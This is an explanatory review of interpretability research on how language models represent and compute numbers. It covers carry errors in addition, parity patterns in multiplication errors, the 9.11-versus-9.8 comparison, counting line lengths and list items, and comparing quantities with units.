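To subtract, the Clock only has to turn the second angle backwards. For 85 − 48 on the period-100 circle, 306° − 172.8° gives 133.2°, the position of 37. This agrees with the patching results in GPT-J, where the helix worked about as well for a − 23 as for addition.

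A network can also reuse its components for addition to do subtraction. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied a small model that added six-digit numbers into a larger one, then trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. The larger model became accurate at both operations and used the copied components for both. In the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the four arithmetic operations shared only some of their important neurons, and about 45% of those important for each operation were important for that operation alone.

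Multiplication is harder to explain with circles, but in modular arithmetic a network can turn it into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a small transformer does this with discrete logarithms, which are the exponents when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network only has to add the exponents 2 and 3, which it can do on circles. Earlier researchers had missed the pattern because they looked for waves in the numbers instead of in their exponents.

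Ordinary products do not wrap around, so this method does not directly apply to a problem such as 23 × 17. In GPT-J, the helix also worked less well for a × 1.5 than for addition. Periodic features may still help with the individual digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a model trained with a standard method got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the full products. A model that did learn the task represented digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, the same short periods that appear in addition.

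## Why do models get arithmetic and decimal comparisons wrong?

In the small open models that researchers have studied most closely, most addition errors happen because the model gets a carry wrong. Multiplication errors follow a different pattern, and the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.8 depends partly on the format of the prompt. When the strongest models of late 2026 write out their reasoning, they make almost no errors in long arithmetic until sums reach hundreds of digits.

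### Four points of failure

A wrong answer to 147 + 255 = 402 can come from at least four faults, and each calls for a different test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes a number poorly | The embedding of 147 resembles that of 146 | Repair the embedding |
| Later layers lose the number or an intermediate result | A probe finds 147 in an early layer but not where the addition happens | Restore the lost value |
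| The calculation is imprecise | Both numbers are intact, but the carry into the hundreds is wrong | Supply the correct carry |
| The answer does not reach the output | A probe reads 402, but the model writes 302 | Change the prompt or the last layers |

Firm evidence shows that poor encoding causes some errors. When Kadlčík and colleagues repaired four badly encoded numbers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model made fewer mistakes in additions with those numbers, though about three quarters of the mistakes remained. Other errors may occur because a model erases a correct result. Štefánik and colleagues made division more accurate in Llama 3.2 3B by removing a layer that seemed to do this.

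### A chain of carries

On paper, people add from right to left. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, which carries a 1 to the tens. The tens add up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which carries a 1 to the hundreds, and the hundreds add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A model that writes the answer one digit at a time from left to right has to start with this 4, which depends on carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

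*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one column to the right to check for a carry when they predict each digit of a sum. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units carry a 1. A model that ignores the units has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are.

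The errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B fit this account. On five sets of 100 sums, both models struggled with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9. Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, but it had the same difficulty between tokens. In sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, it often got the thousands digit wrong.

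The match with overall accuracy is less convincing. *The Lookahead Limitation* predicts that a model with this limit would get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums, and the two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right only 95% of the time overall. Gemma scored at least 97.1%, so it probably has some information about the units digits.

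### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates the carry on a continuous scale. They define the carry potential of a digit position as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate is only slightly too low, it rounds down to 0 and the model writes 3 instead of 4.

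This account and the one-column limit make different predictions. The percentages in the table are only illustrative, because they assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which Wen and colleagues estimated for longer sums in Qwen3-4B.

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds | Wrong carry with noise | Wrong carry with one-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | about 0% | 0% |
| 149 + 259 | 1.08 | 5% | 50% |
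| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two, as expected from a noisy estimate. The noise formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

They then tried to correct the model's output using probes on the final layer that read the sum of the current column and the carry potential. When the model's digit did not fit these two values, they replaced it, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Without a margin for uncertain carries, the method reached 86.7% with both probes, 90.5% when the true column sum replaced the probe's value, and 96.0% when the true carry did. The model's estimate of the carry is therefore weaker than its estimate of the column sum.

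This is the strongest evidence that imprecise calculation causes addition errors, although it comes from one small model. Some of the errors also fit the fourth fault. The method corrected about 30% of the wrong digits using only the model's own activations, so in those cases the information needed for the right digit was present but did not determine the output.

Wen and colleagues could also change a digit by steering the final layer towards a higher or lower carry. This is weaker evidence because the final layer directly sets each digit's score. Pushing the activations for 4 towards those for 5 should favour 5 whether or not the model uses a continuous carry.

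### Long additions in the models of 2025

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found misjudged carries in much larger models too. They gave commercial models from 2025 pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and two kinds of error were especially common:

- In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.
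- In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but moving 555555 one place to the left gives 5679006.

Misaligned numbers and faulty carries together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while the other two models mainly misaligned the numbers.

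Errors on close carries were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries, so a model that fails on 1% of them would get 14% of such sums wrong. This pattern fits an imprecise calculation, but Bie and colleagues could not test the cause directly because they had no access to the commercial models' activations.

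Tokenisation seems to contribute to misalignment. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a 75-digit number fills 25 tokens, but a 76-digit number ends in a token with a single digit. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, most often misaligned numbers by three places, while models with single-digit tokens usually misaligned them by one.

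This suggests that the models either encode place value poorly or lose it before they produce the answer, but the data cannot show which. The models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so splitting numbers into single digits does not fix the problem.

### Multiplication

If multiplication is a series of additions, noisy carries might explain its errors too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in October 2026 with five small open models. They used 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit, including every pair of numbers up to two digits and random samples of the longer ones. The models had to answer within ten tokens, which left little room for written working.

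The noise formula fitted worse than a flat line for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B. One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column passes 17 to the next column, while the carry in a sum of three numbers is never more than 2.

The errors in Qwen3.5-2B had a different pattern. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits it wrote, 92.7% had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. Random errors would match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

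| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

In the units column, 89.8% of the wrong digits had the right parity, but 79.1% would be expected anyway, because three quarters of the products were even and the model produced even digits more often than odd ones. In the ten-thousands column 64% of the wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column 85% were. This looks more like a faulty carry, although only the longest problems have these columns. Wrong answers were usually about the right size, with an average error of 1.1%.

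Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track a digit's parity more reliably than its value, and they link this to the waves in number representations. But a wave with period 2 across whole numbers shows only whether the units digit is even. The parity of the tens digit repeats every 20 numbers, so tracking it would require a wave with period 20 or a separate representation of the tens digit.

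The study examined answers, not activations, so an imprecise calculation is only a plausible cause. Preserving parity also did not guarantee accuracy. The smaller Qwen3.5 model's errors preserved parity less often than the larger model's, but it got more products right.

The evidence that models fail because they lose intermediate results is firmer for small transformers trained only to multiply, the kind studied in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* To multiply two four-digit numbers, a model has to combine many single-digit products and keep them available until it writes the digits they affect. Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025) reports that even 12-layer models failed with standard training because they did not learn to store and retrieve these products. A model got 100% right after training that began with written steps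 and gradually removed them.

According to UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a two-layer model that had failed completely at multiplication reached 99% accuracy after a single addition to its training. Its attention patterns then stored and retrieved partial products. The model therefore had enough capacity for the task, but standard training did not lead it to a working method. Large language models may fail at multiplication for other reasons.

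### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Several language models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, although 9.8 is larger because it equals 9.80. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, blames tokenisation. A tokeniser may split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and the model then compares 11 with 8. Other explanations attribute the error to text in which 9.11 comes after 9.8. Software version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8, and 9.11 can also mean 11 September, which is three days after 8 September, or 9.8.

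In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the prompt format also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always gave the wrong answer when the question was between "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always in its usual chat format. It always gave the right answer when the prompt was a plain question followed by "Answer:". The numbers and their order were the same each time, so how the tokeniser splits them cannot fully explain the errors.

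Sandoval then ran the model on the plain prompt, saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10, and copied it into a run with the Q&A prompt. The model now answered correctly. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough, while seven even heads or all 16 odd heads had no effect.

The repair is much less general than this makes it sound. Sandoval tested five pairs of decimals:

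| Numbers | Plain prompt | Q&A prompt | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | worked |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | failed |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |

The paper's text reports that the repair succeeded for 80% of the pairs, but only two pairs needed it and it worked for one. The main test used 1,000 trials at temperature 0, which removes randomness from the model's choice of tokens, so repeating the same prompt adds little evidence. The appendix also lists the failing Q&A prompt as the one that works. The model's design doesn't distinguish even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so the division between them needs an independent test.

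The table is also evidence against the other explanations. A model that treated the digits after the point as a whole number, or read every decimal as a version number, would get all five pairs wrong, but Llama got three right with both prompts. Associations with particular numbers could still matter, since 9.11 is a famous date and 10.9 and 10.11 are versions of Apple's Mac operating system, but Sandoval did not test them. The error also does not require a separate token for 11. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model still made the error 80% of the time before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 5% of the time afterwards.

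Llama succeeds with the plain prompt, which suggests that it can make the comparison but that the result does not reach the output with the Q&A prompt. The repair is only weak evidence for this, because the copied activations come from a run on the same two numbers and may already contain the answer. Yuchi and colleagues have better evidence that models can fail to output a comparison they have made. On questions that mix scientific and ordinary notation, their probes identified the larger number far more often than the models' answers did.

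These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. Ni tested newer systems and found that Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 could.

### Attempted remedies

In an early remedy, Singh and Strouse removed most of the addition errors of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 just by adding commas to long numbers in the prompt. But developers have long since replaced that generation of models.

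*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* showed in experiments with small models that single-digit tokens make arithmetic easier to learn. Carries remain a problem, because a model that writes the leading digit first has to account for carries from digits it has not yet written. Training a model to write the units digit first avoids this. Ni reports nearly perfect addition in models trained on reversed numbers from the start, but the method helps only with addition, and a program has to put the digits of each answer back in the usual order.

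Other researchers have changed the embeddings:

- xVal uses a single token for all numbers and multiplies its embedding by the number's value. According to Ni, it works well for scientific data but poorly when a task depends on exact digits.
- Abacus embeddings give each digit extra information about its place in the number, which should help the model line up columns.
- Zhou and colleagues, who had found waves in GPT-2-XL, built number embeddings directly from waves in 2025, with one circle for each decimal place.

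Purpose-built embeddings and new tokenisers are hard to add to a finished model. Adopting xVal, for example, means replacing the model's input and output for all numbers, and Ni compares the work involved to training the model again. For existing models, the survey recommends further training on varied number problems or letting the model write out its steps.

### How accurate are current models?

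*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested frontier models on multiplication without written reasoning. Most got more than 90% of three-digit products right but could not do five-digit products.

Written reasoning helps most with long calculations. Ni tested Gemini 3 on a broad set of basic number tasks with minimal and high reasoning. On the longer numbers, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% at the high setting, and calculations improved about three times as much as tasks such as comparing or converting numbers. The high setting used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, although some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in the wrong format.

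In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gives more recent figures, from 31 October 2026. Each model reasoned in writing and answered each of 220 problems once. The addition problems used numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits, and the multiplication problems used numbers with 2 to 20.

| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
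| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 99 of 120 |

Many of the failures on the longest sums happened because the model ran out of the 32,768 tokens allowed, not because it miscalculated. This caused nine of Gemini's 13 errors and most of those in the two open models at the bottom of the table. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they gave complete answers that looked just like correct ones.

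Tools remove most of the remaining risk. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, and its few errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its result.

Mohsenvand also shows that a small model can calculate accurately if it never has to hold a whole sum in its activations. He trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Qwen3.5-0.8B. With it, the model sees only three cells of a written calculation at a time, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the next digit and the new carry. An ordinary program then moves to the next column without calculating anything. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and the model handles every one correctly. A computer-checked proof shows that its steps are therefore correct for numbers of any length, provided the program arranges them properly. The model solved all 220 problems this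 way, whereas the original model solved at most 23.

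## How do models keep a running count?

A model receives a number such as 42 as tokens, but it has to compute the number of characters in a line or items in a list from the preceding text. Researchers can usually decode these counts from the model's activations. In the best-studied case, line length, the counts lie along a curve that the model uses to predict line breaks. Models often give the wrong total for a list even when a probe can decode the right one.

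### Predicting a line break

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model must predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

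In one of their examples, lines are limited to 50 characters, which the model must infer from earlier lines. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum.", would add 10, including the space before it and the full stop. That would bring the line to 52 characters, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

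The model first estimates the number of characters since the last line break, mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. These heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the break by the average token length, then correct for long or short tokens. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, which supports counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line it attends to recent tokens instead and supports a count of about 40, or less if those tokens are short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes reading the count after the second layer still had a typical error of five characters.

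The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of the count. Each feature is a direction from a learned dictionary like that of a sparse autoencoder. At "called", two features are active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. Their relative strengths narrow down the count further than either does alone. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as they would with logarithmic spacing.

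The token for each line break encodes the length of the line it ends, on a similar curve. The vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, but several attention heads transform the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. The heads have different offsets, and one head is not enough because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of three heads separates all the values.

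In its late layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Each pair of values, such as 8 characters left and 10 needed, therefore has its own point, and a flat boundary separates the pairs in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without in 91% of cases. Some errors arise because the next word is uncertain.

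Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by changing the activations near the end of the aluminum prompt:

new activation = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to alter the prediction of a line break. The test used averages for whole counts, so it leaves open whether points between them mean anything. Deleting those dimensions did serious damage only where the next token was a line break.

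The mechanism also makes predictable mistakes. In listings of code changes, the string @@ marks a place where a model may need to restart its count. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, some counting heads attended to both @@ and the line break, which disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code.

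### Why a curve works better than a straight line

A curve can fit more distinguishable points into a limited space. The table compares three ways to place the counts from 1 to 150 within 1 unit of a central point. Its values come from a simplified calculation, not from measurements of Claude's activations.

| Layout | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
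| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles that turn once, twice and three times | 6 | 0.090 |

With three circles, neighbouring counts are almost seven times as far apart as on the line, so the same noise is less likely to make the model confuse them. A longer line would also widen the gaps, but activations for high counts would become very large. Models rescale activations between layers, which would bring the high counts close together again.

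The extra bends make the representations of some distant counts more similar than those of closer counts. In the layout with three circles, for example, counts 53 apart are more alike than counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same kind of ripple in Claude, where similarity falls with distance and then partly recovers. This ripple does little harm when an attention head compares counts, because the head gives most weight to the strongest match.

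A curve also makes the comparison with the line width possible. An attention head scores a match by multiplying vectors. If the count i and the width k were each a position on a single line, the score would be proportional to i × k. A line with 42 of 50 characters would then score the same as one with 21 of 100. On a circle with 2.4° per character, a head can rotate one of the positions and compute

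cos(2.4° × (k − i − 5)),

which is highest when five characters remain, at any width. The nearly full line scores 0.99 and the other scores −1.00.

### The same curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky looked for this structure in open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the number of characters since the last break.

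| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 |

The average activations formed smooth, ordered curves in the models with good probe results. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of the steps from one count to the next turned in the same direction. Individual features again each responded to a limited range of counts. Unlike in Claude, the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers.

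GPT-2 was much weaker, with a best R² of 0.36. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, although it has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more than size here. The smaller of the two Pythia models predicted far fewer breaks than the larger one despite a slightly better probe result, so a readable count is not enough for a model to predict breaks well.

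This work confirms the ordered curve but not the rest of the mechanism. The researchers did not change any activations or examine how attention heads compare character counts with line widths. They also used a single line width, so the number of characters already in a line nearly determines how many are left, and a probe could have read either quantity.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and number size

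In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted how many principal components captured 90% of the variation between the averages.

| Quantity | Best probe result on new data | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
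| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation of code | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, by power of ten | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar report that all three models represent table columns and bracket depth along a one-dimensional curve. Indentation and table rows took more dimensions in the Gemma models but only one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The models' representations of number size showed no clear order.

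The result for brackets is doubtful. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. The single component may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The probes also got at least 99% of their training examples right but little more than half of the new ones.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a value follows from the token itself, as they think it does for brackets and columns. This explanation is unconvincing because bracket depth and column position both depend on earlier tokens. A closing bracket can look the same at depth 2 and depth 5, and a column separator can look the same in every column.

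In their ablations, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions of a token's activation with those from a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 94% to 11%, which is chance for nine columns. Replacing random directions had almost no effect. They did not measure the model's output, so the test shows which directions the probe relies on but not whether the model uses them.

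In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) intervened on the representation of nesting depth in transformers trained on artificial languages that require counting, and measured the effect on their output. The models' predictions failed almost completely. Because the experiment measured output, it is better evidence that models use the representation, but these models had learned only such languages.

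### Counting repeated words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

Linear probes could still recover the count at the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, their R² was above 0.99 in every layer after the embedding, including the layers where the wrong answer formed. But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have been detecting the prompt's length rather than the count.

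To find where the right answer was lost, Venkatesh applied each model's output step to activations from earlier layers. This gives the number the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. In all three failing models, the wrong answer became fixed at an MLP about 85 to 93% of the way through the network.

| Model | Layer | Favoured number before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
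| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 of 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 of 28 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24 of 28 | 7 | 8 |

Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count. Only Llama 3.2 3B clearly fits this description. The smaller Llama already favoured a wrong number before the MLP, and the method could not have detected a 10 in Qwen, which splits that number into two tokens.

Removing the MLP's output supports the same distinction. In Llama 3.2 1B, the answer for ten words stayed at 8, while those for 12 and 15 words changed from 8 to 16. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average on lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, each within one of the true count. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also made this model answer 10. The MLP therefore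 causes much of the larger model's error, while the smaller model fails to turn the count into the right number even without it.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes that the output layer cannot read the count because the count's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for digits. Retraining only the output weights for nine digits in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but it got nothing right when it could write freely. Retraining a small part of the attention heads instead raised accuracy on free answers to 83.1%, so the output weights are at most part of the problem. The near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence, because random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular too, and later layers could still convert the count into a form the output layer can read.

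### Larger models and longer lists

Larger models can also answer wrongly when the correct count is readable from their internal activations. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. But a probe trained on lists of up to 10 items never predicted much more than 10 for longer lists, so it had not found a general counter.

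The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number for an odd count, while Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP corrected 20% of the errors on odd counts in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. Across a wider set of lists in Qwen, the same change corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on rows of identical items. Half of the models lost the exact count by about 50 items, and the best kept it up to 627. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, changing the count that a probe reads at the final token did not change the answer. Shifting the count at every item, from the middle layers on, changed the answer in three of the six. A probe on the final token can therefore find a copy of the count that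 the model doesn't use. In lists with other items mixed in, the count and the list's length had separate directions, so a probe can distinguish the two in these models.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without written reasoning and found that it did not raise the median counting limit. They argue that a model can't match a number in its written reasoning to one of many identical items. Distinct items are easier to keep track of. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three models list the items before counting them, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100%.

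Models also rely on an internal count when they write such a list. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports an experiment in which models listed cities one by one. Patching the activations from the sixth city into the position of the fifth, for example, should make the model skip the sixth and continue with the seventh. A Qwen model did this in 24 of 30 trials, and a Gemma model in 21 of 30.

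## How do models combine a number with its unit?

When small open models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, their answers depend partly on which number and which unit is larger, not only on the two lengths. The models rarely go wrong when one quantity is many times the other, but often do when the two are close. Only one study has looked for the mechanism inside models that generate text. For currencies, doses and physical dimensions, researchers have tested models' answers but not their activations.

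### Two ways to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m

A length of 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, even though 110 is the larger number. To compare them, a model could convert both to a common scale, as 1.1 m and 1.2 m. Or it could weigh two conflicting cues. The number 110 is much larger than 1.2, which suggests that 110 cm is longer, but a centimetre is much smaller than a metre, which suggests that 1.2 m is longer.

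Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues compare these two accounts in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They describe each pair by its quantity margin,

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s(u) is the size of the unit u, measured here in metres. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. The examples use logarithms to base 10, so a margin of 1 means a tenfold difference.

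| Pair | Difference between numbers | Difference between units | Quantity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m and 2 cm | 2.18 | 2 | 4.18 |
| 500 cm and 2 km | 2.40 | −5 | −2.60 |
| 900 mm and 2 m | 2.65 | −3 | −0.35 |
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2 | −0.04 |

For 300 m and 2 cm, both cues favour the first length. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, they almost cancel out.

In the conversion account, the model combines each number with its unit and then compares the two totals. In the cue account, it compares number with number and unit with unit, then combines the results. A model that did either exactly would always be right, so only its errors and internal activity can show which account fits better.

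### More errors near a margin of zero

Sasaki and colleagues tested five base models, which had no training in following instructions: three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and two Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They also tested two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The questions used numbers from 0.001 to 10,000 and five sets of units:

- metric lengths, from millimetres to kilometres
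- imperial lengths, from inches to miles
- metric masses, from milligrams to tonnes
- metric and imperial lengths together
- grams, kilograms, ounces and pounds.

Accuracy fell when the margin was close to zero in every model and every set of units. The next table comes from a check on answer format, in which the model either wrote out the larger quantity or chose between A and B.

| Size of the margin | Larger quantity divided by smaller | Correct, written out | Correct, A or B |
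|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 75–79% | 79–82% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87–88% | 91–93% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92–93% | 97–99% |
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. Spelling out a unit, as in "centimeter" instead of "cm", usually helped a little. Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity in 94% of cases when the order of the two was swapped.

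This pattern fits both accounts, because a model that converted each length to a common scale with some noise would also confuse lengths that are close together. Other models may do much worse, since Cacioli found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances in different units.

### What predicts the model's preference?

To separate the accounts, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, using the probabilities it gave to each answer's words. They fitted formulas that predict this preference from different properties of a pair. Each formula is a weighted sum, which they fitted on 20,000 pairs and tested on 5,000 others. The results below are R² values for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

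| What the formula uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| How far apart the numbers and the units are | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Whether each length passes certain limits on a common scale | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The quantity margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |

For close pairs, the signs of the two cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explain about 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while lengths on a common scale explain 3 or 4%. Any two of the metric units differ in size by a factor of at least ten, so when the units in a close pair differ, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit. The signs then contain no information about which length is larger, and can predict only a general preference for large numbers or large units.

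When both quantities have the same unit, the larger number is the right answer. The tests seem to include such pairs, so some of the 76% probably reflects correct comparisons rather than a misleading shortcut.

The choice of formula also exaggerates the gap. A model that confidently picked the larger length every time would switch abruptly from one answer to the other at a margin of zero. A sign changes just as abruptly, but a weighted sum fitted to pairs of all sizes changes too gradually to match this. This is also why the exact differences between the numbers and units, in the second row, do so much worse than their signs.

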